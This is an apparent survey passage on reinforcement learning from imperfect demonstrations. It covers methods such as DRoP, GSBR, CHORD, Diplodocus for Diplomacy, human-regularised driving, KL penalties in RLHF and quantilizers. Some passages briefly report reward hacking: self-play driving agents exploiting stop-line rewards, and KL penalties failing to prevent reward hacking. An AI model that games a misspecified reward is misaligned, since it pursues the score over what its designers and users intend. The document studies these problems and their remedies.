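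It does so through the update. For a recorded step, let δ be the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current estimate for the demonstrated action. Ordinary Q-learning would move only that action's estimate. Normalised actor-critic also accounts for the effect of each change on V. When the estimates are stored in a table, its main update with step size η is

- demonstrated action: Q rises by ηδ · (1 − π(a_E | s))
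- every other action: Q falls by ηδ · π(a | s)

With four equally likely actions and ηδ = 0.1, the demonstrated action gains 0.075 and each of the others loses 0.025. If the demonstrated action turns out worse than expected, δ is negative, so that action loses value and the others gain. A harmful human mistake therefore lowers the value of that action before the agent has practised. Another term keeps the overall level of V consistent with the rewards.

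Letting the agent's value estimates decide only works if the recordings include rewards and those rewards reflect the demonstrator's mistakes. A slow route that still reaches the goal looks fine until the agent has something to compare it with. In theory, the method also needs weights to correct for the difference between the demonstrator's choices and the agent's. Gao and colleagues left the weights out because results were consistently better without them, so the theory does not fully cover the method they tested.

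Their larger tests used the racing game Torcs. Three non-expert players each drove for three hours, producing about 150,000 recorded steps. DQfD was ahead at first on this human data, but normalised actor-critic soon overtook it and finished highest. Behaviour cloning did much worse than either.

"Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations" also tested bad demonstrations under controlled conditions, using a trained agent instead of people and making it choose the action it rated lowest in 30%, 50% or 80% of steps. These errors happened during play, so they also affected later situations. Behaviour cloning's performance fell most and DQfD's fell sharply, while normalised actor-critic still performed well at all three levels. This is good evidence that learning from recorded rewards tolerates blatant errors, but weaker evidence that it tolerates human ones. A driver who deliberately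 picks the worst action soon loses reward, whereas the error of a person who always brakes slightly early is much harder for the critic to detect.

### Replacing the clock with confidence

The successors to Human-Agent Transfer moved toward the same idea in two steps. In CHAT (2017), Wang and Taylor trained a classifier on the demonstrations that outputs both an action and a confidence in it. When it is the demonstrator's turn to guide the agent, the agent follows the suggestion only if the confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8. Otherwise it takes a default or random action. As in Human-Agent Transfer, the probability of following the demonstrator still decays over time.

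CHAT improved on Human-Agent Transfer most when the teacher was poor. In Keepaway, a person imitating a novice kept the ball for an average of 7.45 seconds. With those demonstrations, the best version of Human-Agent Transfer raised the agent's initial performance by 1.44 seconds and CHAT raised it by 3.49. With demonstrations of a simple but competent strategy, the gains were 2.53 and 3.42 seconds, respectively.

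However, CHAT's confidence measures how predictable the demonstrator is rather than how good. A teacher who makes the same mistake every time produces a very confident classifier. CHAT discards inconsistent advice and low-confidence predictions, but it can detect a consistent error only through the agent's later experience.

Wang and Taylor addressed this in 2018 with DRoP, which learns from reward how well each source of actions performs. For every state it stores one score for the demonstrator's advice, CP(s), and another for the agent's own values, CQ(s). After a step, only the score of the source that chose the action changes:

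C(s) ← (1 − F) · C(s) + F · [G + γ C(s′)]

DRoP updates the demonstrator's score using a learning rate, F, and a reward, G, and scales one of the two by the classifier's confidence. The agent usually follows the source with the higher score. Occasionally it picks a source at random, with odds that favour the better one, which gives a source that did badly early on another chance. DRoP has no task-wide reuse probability, so there is no decay factor to tune.

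Wang and Taylor argue that bad demonstrations cannot harm the final result because, once the scores have converged, the agent follows inferior advice with a probability below the small exploration rate ε. The argument depends on the scores eventually being accurate, which requires enough visits to every state.

Tests of DRoP on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, fit this argument. The demonstrations came from other agents. With random demonstrations, the DRoP agent ended up using them for about 2% of its actions and scored roughly the same as an agent with none, 942 against 951. With the best set, whose demonstrator averaged 821, it scored 2,411 and still used the demonstrations for 32% of its actions. The agent far outperformed its demonstrator overall but still had use for the demonstrations in some states, and a fixed schedule would have withdrawn them there too.

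### Choosing among human behaviours and refining them

Modern robots often start from a large model that has imitated many people and can produce several behaviours in the same situation. *GSBR* (Xu, Berg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of improving on such a base policy. *Mode selection* means picking the best of the behaviours the model already produces. If the model sometimes reaches for a cup and sometimes for the bowl beside it, and the task is to fetch the cup, the agent should stop reaching for the bowl. *Local refinement* means adjusting a behaviour slightly beyond anything the model would do, for instance by gripping the cup a little lower.

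Xu and colleagues argue that the usual penalties obstruct one or the other. A KL penalty charges the agent for abandoning common behaviour even when it is useless for the task. A hard restriction to the base policy's support allows the agent to abandon it but rules out anything new. Their method, geometric support behavior regularization (GSBR), charges nothing inside the support and a growing amount outside it. The actor maximises

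Q(s, a) − α · d(a)²

where d(a) is the distance from action a to the nearest action in the support, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Calculating the exact support of a large model is impractical, so GSBR estimates it from samples:

1. Draw N actions from the base policy in the current state. Eight were enough in the experiments.
2. For each sample, measure the distance to its nearest neighbour.
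3. Set a radius r at a high quantile of those distances, which prevents a few isolated samples from inflating it.
4. Treat every action within r of some sample as supported. For any other action, d is the distance to the nearest sample minus r.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose the action is a sideways reach in centimetres, with the bowl on the left and the cup on the right. Eight samples give −10.5, −10.3, −10.0, −9.8, −9.6, −9.3, 9.8 and 10.2. At the 90% quantile the radius is 0.4, so the free zones run from −10.9 to −8.9 and from 9.4 to 10.6. The agent can always reach for the cup without penalty. A KL penalty for the same choice would be about 1.39 times the imitation weight, because the agent would be giving up the behaviour in three-quarters of the samples. Reaching to 11.6 is 1 centimetre beyond the free zone and adds a penalty of α, so it is worthwhile if the value rises by more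 than α. A penalty on the distance to every sample would favour their average, −4.9, where there is nothing to grasp.

The samples can miss a rare behaviour. With eight samples, the chance of missing a behaviour is 10% if the model produces it 25% of the time, and 66% if the model produces it 5% of the time. When that happens, GSBR penalises the behaviour as if it were new. Xu and colleagues prove that the expected error shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, but in their ablation on a block-moving task, 16 or 32 samples worked no better than eight.

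They tested GSBR on 19 simulated tasks from four benchmarks, against seven other methods that also learn from a frozen base policy. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, for some of the methods.

| Method | How it uses the base policy | RoboMimic | OGBench | OCBench | LIBERO | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | No further learning | 44 | 0 | 41 | 49 | 33 |
| TD3+BC | Pull toward the average sample | 96 | 73 | 98 | 54 | 79 |
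| RLT | Pull toward one random sample | 96 | 90 | 98 | 86 | 92 |
| BFN | Take the sample with the highest value | 86 | 69 | 88 | 66 | 77 |
| EXPO | Small corrections, then take the best | 97 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 89 |
| GSBR | No penalty near samples, growing penalty beyond | 98 | 99 | 99 | 85 | 95 |

GSBR raised success from 33% to 95%. BFN, which can only choose among samples, reached 77%, and the gap suggests how much an agent loses when it cannot refine them. GSBR also had the highest throughput, which is the success rate divided by the average length of an attempt. On a scale where 1 is the best method on each task, it scored 0.95, about 23% above RLT, the next best at 0.77. Setting GSBR's radius to zero, which pulls the actor toward individual samples, cut throughput on the block-moving task from 1.00 to 0.66.

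GSBR's higher success rate than RLT's comes mostly from OGBench, and largely from one task there, which GSBR completed 95% of the time and RLT 58%. On the other 14 tasks, their success rates differ by about one percentage point. Xu and colleagues describe the recordings as human for only one of the four benchmarks, RoboMimic. Most methods succeeded about 95% of the time there, and GSBR's advantage was mainly speed, with 20% higher throughput than the next-best method. Xu and colleagues have not yet tested GSBR on a real robot.

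GSBR suggests that designers can remove one part of demonstration bias and keep another. At the start of training, it drops the preference for the demonstrators' most frequent actions, but throughout training it keeps the preference for actions similar to theirs. Action D in the earlier four-action table, which nobody demonstrated, had an infinite KL penalty. Under GSBR, it would have a finite penalty that depends on its distance from a demonstrated action. This requires a meaningful distance between actions. Two grips a centimetre apart are nearly the same, but two Go moves on neighbouring points can have opposite consequences.

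### Weighting expert examples in language models

Words also have no natural distance of this kind, and many recent methods for training language models don't use a critic. They sample several answers to a question and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. Because these methods don't estimate a value for each word, designers have used the model's own uncertainty to decide how much it should learn from an expert's example. In the work described here, the main experts were other models, chiefly DeepSeek-R1, rather than people.

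Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, call their method CHORD. It combines a reinforcement learning loss with an imitation loss in proportions 1 − μ and μ. A refined version also weights each token (a word or part of a word) in the expert's answer by

p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model being trained gives to that token. A token at 50% has a weight of 0.25, while a token at 1% or 99% has about 0.01. The model thus learns little from what it already knows, and little from steps so foreign that copying them would disrupt its way of reasoning.

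The token weights changed how much the schedule mattered. Without them, a fixed μ gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone and sometimes did worse, whereas reducing μ from 0.9 to 0.05 helped. With them, a fixed μ of 0.1 worked well. Zhang and colleagues also compared several ways of weighting tokens on competition mathematics, with these results in per cent:

| Weight on expert tokens | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
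|---|---|---|---|
| No expert examples | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| p(1 − p) | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Only the 5% of tokens where the model is least certain | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 |
| More weight on less likely tokens | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Giving the most weight to the expert tokens to which the agent assigned the lowest probability worked much worse than training without an expert. CHORD instead gives almost no weight to a token with a probability of 0.1%, however useful it is, even though an unexpected step may be exactly what the agent should learn from the expert.

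Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, use uncertainty almost the opposite way. Their imitation weight is

0.5 · exp(−H)

where H is the *entropy* of the model's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The weight is 0.5 when the model is certain, 0.18 when H is 1 and 0.07 when H is 2. Fu and colleagues reduce imitation when the model is unsure because they want to prevent the expert's unfamiliar style from destabilising it. If the model becomes more certain during training, imitation gets *stronger*, so SRFT does not withdraw the expert as the learner improves.

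SRFT averaged 59.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. Replacing its adaptive imitation weight with a constant 1.0 lowered this by 4.0 points, and doing the same to a related weight on the model's own correct answers lowered it by 2.9. The first comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting, because 1.0 is at least twice any value the adaptive weight can take. A smaller constant, such as 0.2, might have done as well as the adaptive weight.

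Both methods respond to the model's uncertainty, but neither checks at each token whether the model's alternative would be better than the expert's, and a model can be confident but wrong. The methods are therefore only partial counterparts to the Q-filter, though they avoid depending on a critic that may be wrong.

### Where the critic knows least

The main objection to letting value estimates decide is that they are least reliable for actions far from the data, where the agent most needs them if it is to overrule the human. The critic has to extrapolate away from the demonstrations, and an actor that searches for high estimates will find actions whose value the critic overestimates. This problem arises even when the reward is right. Training an accurate critic on a wrong reward raises a different problem.

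The errors also spread back to earlier states, just as information about real rewards does. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 10 can add 3.7 to the estimated value of a state a hundred steps earlier. The Q-filter may then switch off imitation in a state where the agent's immediate action is ordinary, because the critic's estimate includes a later reward that doesn't exist.

Defenders can reply that practice corrects overestimates, because the agent tries the action it overrates and lowers its estimate when the results are worse than predicted. Like the defence of fixed schedules, this reply is strong in a simulator but weak where a trial is dangerous or the state is rare, which is also where human caution is most valuable.

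Support penalties such as GSBR's partly address the objection by limiting how far a critic's errors can move the agent from the support. If the estimate rises by g for each unit of distance beyond the support, the actor stops at a distance of g/(2α), so an error with a gentle slope causes only a small departure. For further protection, Xu and colleagues train ten critics and set their learning targets to the average prediction minus half the standard deviation, which lowers the target where the critics' predictions differ. But the penalty is finite, so a large enough overestimate can still outweigh it.

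GSBR's penalty offers no protection against bad actions inside the support of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrators used a bad grip 5% of the time. If the agent used only that grip, a KL penalty would be about three times the imitation weight, because people rarely used it. GSBR applies no penalty once its samples include the grip, so the choice depends entirely on the critic. This lets the agent adopt rare habits, whether good or bad. The critic is at least more likely to have data on a grip that people used than on one that nobody has tried.

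The penalty for an action also stays the same however much the agent learns about it. Because the base policy is frozen, an action 2 centimetres outside the support receives a penalty of 4α on the first attempt and the same penalty after ten thousand successes. By then the critic's value estimate for that action may be more accurate than its estimates for many of the demonstrated ones. A rule based fully on evidence would widen the free zone as reliable experience accumulated, but it would require a way to determine when the critic had become reliable, as the Q-filter does.

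## The case for keeping the bias permanently

Even a perfectly accurate critic would predict only the reward that the designers specified. People who drive, negotiate or answer questions also follow rules that designers seldom include in a reward function, such as how long to wait at a junction or what an ally expects in return for help. Their behaviour reflects these rules whether or not anyone can list them. Some researchers would therefore keep the imitation weight β above zero until training ends. They argue that reducing β to zero discards this information, and that further training cannot restore it if the reward does not depend on those rules.

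In the regularised objective, even a very small pull towards the base policy can preserve a human convention. When two actions earn the same reward, the exponential formula keeps their relative probabilities exactly as they were in the base policy, for any β above zero. Suppose an agent earns reward for arriving without a crash and practises among copies of itself. Every car runs the same policy, so choosing a side of the road is effectively one decision, and left and right earn the same reward. If the base policy favours the right by 999 to 1, even a tiny β preserves that preference, whereas at β = 0 both sides are optimal and training may settle on the left.

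If following a convention lowers the agent's reward, a stronger pull toward the demonstrations is needed to preserve it. Suppose people give way at a certain junction 99 times in 100, and pushing in raises the reward by 0.05. Giving way stays the more probable action only if β, the strength of the pull, exceeds 0.05 divided by the natural logarithm of 99, or about 0.011. The designers have to set β without knowing how much reward the agent will gain by breaking each convention.

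### Strong among copies, weak among people

The clearest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Taking a defended province usually requires support from another unit, and the support counts only if it matches the move exactly. Players therefore need allies, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. In a draw, each player's score is their number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts, so equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3%.

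In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after adjusting for luck. In the seven-player game, however, one DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, scored 11.0%, less than an equal share, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

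Lack of skill does not explain this pattern. The researchers trained a second DORA the same way from a different random starting point, and each version did badly among six copies of the other, scoring 7.5% and 3.2%. Each had apparently learned its own conventions about who supports whom and where to attack. Such conventions can be stable because a player who abandons them alone gives orders that don't fit with anyone else's.

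*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains why this problem did not arise in Go. In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee disappears when players need each other's cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. AlphaGo Zero's success without human data is therefore weak evidence that human data is unnecessary in games with allies.

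### A human policy in search and in training

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a family of methods called piKL. Each player in the agent's calculations maximises the regularised objective, with a policy τ cloned from human games as the base policy and λ as the imitation weight. piKL applies this objective even when the agent is choosing a move by searching through possible actions and replies.

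In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used a cloned policy to guide ordinary tree search, which approximates a KL-regularised objective. A model cloned from chess players rated around 1900 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. Adding search raised this to 54.3%, although the weakest pull toward the cloned policy that they tried lowered it to 52.4%. Many settings improved both prediction and playing strength, and with some the agent won more than 90% of games against the cloned policy alone. This is probably because strong players plan ahead, which a cloned policy does poorly. A moderate pull can therefore produce an agent that is both stronger and more human-like than an exact imitator.

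The 2022 Diplomacy agent, Diplodocus, extends piKL by allowing for differences between people. It chooses a move as follows:

1. A network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. The program repeatedly adjusts all seven players' policies to one another. In each round it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because some people follow habit more closely than others.
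3. In each round, a player's policy is proportional to exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)]. Q(a) is the action's average score against the others' moves so far, and κ is a number that shrinks as the rounds go on. With κ at zero, this is the earlier exponential formula with λ in place of β.
4. The agent then plays its own move with λ fixed at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses higher values to open more like a person.

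The values of λ have very different effects. If people choose one action 1,000 times less often than another, then at λ = 0.1 the rarer action becomes more probable only if it raises the expected score by 0.69, out of a maximum of 1. At λ = 0.0001, a gain of 0.0007 is enough. Diplodocus thus models other players as often following human habits, while its own move can depart from them for almost any advantage.

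During training, the same kind of search runs in self-play games, and the networks learn from its results while τ stays fixed. The value estimates therefore describe what happens when players continue in a fairly human way. Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions. Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High trained with 0.01 and 0.1.

In games among a mixed population of agents, the two versions trained with a pull toward human play scored 29% and 28%, while DORA scored 13%. An agent that started from human-trained networks but had no such pull afterward scored 15%, and a version of it that kept its human-trained action proposals fixed during training games scored 20%. These results suggest that a human starting point loses much of its benefit once training is free to drift. But the agents also used different search methods, so the pull may not account for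 the whole difference.

### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then organised 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. The table ranks participants with at least five games by Elo, a rating that adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the starting position. BRBot, another agent in the tournament, learned the best replies to an exact imitation of human play, but nothing pulled its own actions toward human play.

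| Participant | Elo rank (of 43) | Elo | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Highest-rated human | 2 | 162 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

The gap of 14 points between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error. The gap of 4 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say that the tournament alone does not clearly separate the two. The tournament also does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The contractor running it ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

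Three expert players reviewed anonymised games. All chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to work with, though they disagreed about which, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". One expert criticised DORA for misjudging what people were likely to do and for ignoring that a player might take revenge.

BRBot, which achieved a respectable result, and Diplodocus, which used a tiny λ for its own moves, both needed a permanent source of information about people, but they used it mainly to predict the other players. A designer could accept this evidence and still let the agent's own actions differ greatly from human ones.

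### Driving with half an hour of human data

Drivers also have to anticipate one another, and a policy trained only among copies of itself learns misleading expectations of other drivers. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained simulated cars to reach a destination within eight seconds. The reward was 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, with no terms for lanes, distances or road rules. They cloned a policy from 30 minutes of recorded human driving and penalized departures from it throughout reinforcement learning.

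The table gives results, in per cent, for 10,000 traffic scenes the agents had not trained on. "Among recordings" means that one car follows the policy while all the others replay what human drivers did.

| Policy | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recordings | Arrivals among recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 14.1 | 14.4 | 44.0 |
| Self-play without a pull | 8.9 | 27.3 | 67.4 |
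| Self-play with a pull | 6.4 | 14.7 | 76.3 |

Without the pull toward human driving, the collision rate tripled when recordings of human drivers replaced copies of the trained policy in the other cars. With the pull, the rate started lower and more than doubled. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured human-likeness by how far the cars strayed on average from the paths the human drivers had taken. On the training scenes, the pull cut this error from 1.32 to 0.54 and lowered the arrival rate by only about one percentage point. The recorded cars cannot brake or swerve, so these figures only roughly indicate how the trained cars would perform among people.

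Their penalty also reverses the usual KL divergence. It uses KL(τ ‖ π), which averages over the actions people take instead of the ones the agent takes. If an agent does something entirely new 10% of the time and otherwise copies people, its penalty is only 0.105 times the imitation weight, whereas the usual version would be infinite. The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to anything the cloned policy does. The agent can therefore learn new behavior, but it keeps some probability of repeating every human habit, including bad ones. The trained agents still learned to avoid many errors in the data. Replaying the recorded drivers' estimated actions took cars off the road more than 12% of the time, but the trained agents left it only 2–4% of the time.

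Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained driving agents for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a penalty of 1 for collisions and for leaving the road. Agents trained without human data caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes when driving among recorded drivers. Pulling the agents toward a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human data reduced this to 0.7%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving caused collisions in 1.6%.

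Despite this improvement, the proportion of cars that arrived safely hardly changed with 30 minutes of data (96.8% against 96.7%), because the share leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. With only ten minutes of data, the proportion arriving safely fell to 94.1%, which suggests that a poor human model can be worse than none. Both driving papers mainly compare a constant pull with no pull, so they don't show whether a pull that faded late in training would have lost the benefit.

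### Putting the conventions in the reward instead

The strongest counter-example is GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator and training system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They used it to train a driving policy on about 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic without any human data. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including one with recorded human drivers, so self-play without human demonstrations can produce a policy that copes with human traffic.

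GIGAFLOW's designers put human knowledge into the reward. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulated world to produce natural and cautious driving. Besides arriving and avoiding collisions, the terms covered behavior such as keeping to a lane and stopping at red lights. Designers had to think of each term and decide its weight, which Cornelisse and colleagues consider slow and brittle compared with collecting half an hour of human driving. However, engineers can read and change a reward term, while a cloned policy mixes useful conventions with mistakes, with nothing to mark which is which.

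A later attempt at the same approach shows how easily something gets left out. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, using ideas from GIGAFLOW. The cars usually turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions, but they performed worse than GIGAFLOW on standard benchmarks. They exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate.

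Better reward terms could fix the first two faults. The third arises because a car trained among copies of itself learns that others will make room. Designers can vary the simulated drivers, as GIGAFLOW did, but they then need some idea of how real drivers vary. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without demonstrations, gives each type its own dynamics, rewards and goals. *SPACeR* (2025) describes GIGAFLOW's driving as robust but lists divergence from human behaviour as one of the main problems in using self-play on real roads.

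The useful information can also come from a program instead of recordings of people. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024) trained a robot to navigate a simulated hospital with a constant bias toward what a conventional planning program would do. They say this reduces the need for a finely tuned reward and keeps the robot near behaviour that engineers understand. They did not trust the bias to guarantee safety, so they added a supervisor that hands control to a slow, simple program when the robot gets too close to an obstacle.

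### The penalty in training from human feedback

Developers have used the permanent pull most widely in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first fine-tune a model on example answers, originally written by people. Raters then compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, developers train the language model on the regularised objective, with the reward model's score as the reward and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the base policy. They usually keep β above zero until training stops, even though the extra copy takes up memory. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) set out to offset this extra memory use in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

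Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). It keeps the model's summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on, and it helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. The first reason matters more here. Raters can compare only a limited number of answers, so the reward model's scores become less reliable as answers differ more from the ones compared, and training can favour answers it overrates, as can also happen with a critic. Sidahmed and colleagues also warn about overfitting the reward function, and mention stopping early or training fewer parameters as other remedies.

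In language training, the penalty for moving away from human demonstrations compensates for a reward that is trustworthy only near familiar text. This differs from the argument about Diplomacy, where the score was exactly what the designers wanted and the other players were the unknown. The argument for language training is weaker in mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The penalty's effectiveness is also disputed, since researchers have proved that it can fail to prevent reward hacking.

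Keeping a model permanently close to human behavior also requires a fixed anchor, the policy that the penalty keeps it near. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The researchers always used the same human-cloned policy as the anchor to stop the final agent from drifting away from human conventions. If developers instead periodically replaced the anchor with the latest model, the penalty would slow the drift without limiting its total size. If another model wrote the example answers, as is now common, the anchor preserves that model's habits rather than people's.

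### When the wrong reward still works

Surprising evidence for staying close to the data comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never practises. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents in all, using five learning methods. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. Agents trained with the wrong rewards often hopped better than both the policy that had produced the data and a clone of it. A few beat agents trained with the true reward.

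Offline methods are usually *pessimistic*, meaning that they assume a poor outcome wherever the recordings provide no evidence. The recordings are also biased, because they stop when the robot falls and so don't show what happens next. A pessimistic agent therefore avoids falling, whatever the reward.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this can overcome even a negated reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so that a pessimistic method values an unknown future at −100. Suppose also that good hopping earns −0.8 per step under the negated reward, or −80 if it continues forever. Falling leads almost at once to a state with no recorded future, worth about −100, so the agent keeps hopping. This result depends on the fall leading somewhere unknown, because an agent that had learned that a fall ends the episode with a value of zero would fall as soon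 as it could. Li and colleagues removed the final steps of failed attempts from the hopping data when they used wrong rewards, so their agents did not have that information.

Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic agent nearly maximises the reward it is given, right or wrong, while staying within the recorded behaviour over the long run. If all behaviour within that limit is nearly optimal under the true reward, the agent does well whichever reward it is trained on. Behaviour cloning lacks this long-term caution. In a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid, the cloned agent failed, while a pessimistic agent reached the key with all three wrong rewards.

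The effect weakens when the recordings allow many ways of surviving. In a task with a running robot, every recording lasted 1,000 steps, so length did not indicate quality. In most cases, agents trained with wrong rewards did at best about as well as the policy that produced the data. When the recordings ranged from useless to expert running, performance fell as the reward got further from the true one. More varied data, which normally helps an agent with the right reward, can therefore hurt one with the wrong reward. Results also varied by method, and one method failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a walking task.

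Artificial policies generated the hopping, walking and running data, and scripts with added noise generated the data for a set of robot-arm tasks, so people did not demonstrate any of these tasks. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning and Implicit Human Bias in Data* (2023), a workshop version of the paper, attributes the human bias to how people collect data, for example by cutting off failures. Designers can use this bias deliberately. When Li and colleagues deleted all unsafe steps from a safety benchmark and trained ordinary pessimistic agents on the rest, the agents performed about as well as specialised safety methods, except on one group of tasks. The bias can also favour the wrong behaviour, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour.

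### Quantilizers

None of the methods so far caps how much more often the agent takes a particular harmful action than people do. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a rule that does. A *quantilizer* ranks the actions of a base policy by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q of its probability, and samples from that fraction in the original proportions. No action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the base policy. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

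expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base policy

The designers don't need to identify or measure the damage that the reward ignores. Suppose an agent with q = 0.1 draws 1,000 plans from a human-like policy, ranks them by reward and chooses at random among the best 100. If two of the 1,000 would do serious damage, then in the worst case both are among the 100, and the chance of damage rises from 0.2% to 2%. An agent that always took the highest-ranked plan might cause the damage every time.

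For the four actions in the earlier table, a KL-penalised policy with β = 0.417 earns the same average reward as a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.417 | 29% | 32% | 39% | 1.10 |

If the reward for C is too high and C is harmful, the quantilizer causes harm 10% of the time and the penalised policy 39%. If B is the harmful action instead, the figures are 90% and 32%. The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most useful against harms that people rarely cause.

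The same limit applies to rare successes. If a person got all twenty choices right in 12% of attempts at the earlier task, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have enough good attempts to succeed every time. If the person succeeded in only 1% of attempts, the quantilizer would succeed in at most 10%. These figures assume that the quantilizer ranks whole attempts. If it ranked each choice separately, the factor of 10 could apply at all twenty steps, giving a bound of 10²⁰, which is too large to be useful.

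The base policy also has to be safe enough to begin with. If ordinary human plans carried a 5% risk of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the risk to 50% without breaking its guarantee.

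## Whether demonstrators are near-optimal, and what follows if they are not

Most methods that learn from demonstrations depend, as a quantilizer does, on how good the demonstrator is. Gao and colleagues observed in 2018 that earlier methods, including DQfD, assume near-optimal demonstrations. But "near-optimal" has several meanings in this literature, and a person can be near-optimal in one sense while falling far short in another.

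### What "near-optimal" means

The strictest meaning is the one given earlier, a small gap in total reward. With V* for the highest expected total reward and V_E for the expert's, it requires

V* − V_E ≤ ε_E

for some small number ε_E. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses this definition.

Researchers who try to work out people's goals from their behaviour usually assume *noisy rationality* instead, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The person may take any action, but better actions are exponentially more likely:

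π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

Normalised actor-critic uses the same formula for its policy, with α setting how random the choices are.

The person in the earlier example gets each of twenty choices right 90% of the time, and only a perfect run earns the reward of 1. A right choice keeps that reward possible and a wrong one loses it, so odds of 9 to 1 fit the formula exactly, with α at 0.46. Yet this noisily rational person succeeds in only 12% of attempts, so their average reward is 0.88 below the maximum of 1.

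Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, ask for much less. Their method, POfD, assumes only that early in training the expert's actions are better than the agent's by some average margin δ. The expert need not be better than every policy, because the agent also learns from reward and may overtake the expert later. POfD trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations and changes the reward to

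r − λ log D(s, a)

where D is the probability, according to the classifier, that the agent produced the step. The more a step looks like the expert's, the larger the bonus. Kang and colleagues prove that the expert's margin adds δ/(1 − γ) to a lower bound on the next policy's total reward, though the bound also falls as the agent moves away from the expert. With a discount factor of 0.99, a margin of 0.01 adds 1.

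Even this assumption can be demanding, because it measures the expert's action by what happens if the *agent* carries on afterwards. A random agent would almost certainly make a mistake later, so the right choice on the first of the twenty steps is worth only about 0.000002 more than the wrong one, compared with 1 more on the last step. This margin also disappears once the agent catches up with the expert, and the part of the guarantee that depends on it no longer holds.

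A recent robotics method relies on a version of noisy rationality. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, start from a policy cloned from successful human demonstrations and extract value estimates from it:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) + H(s)

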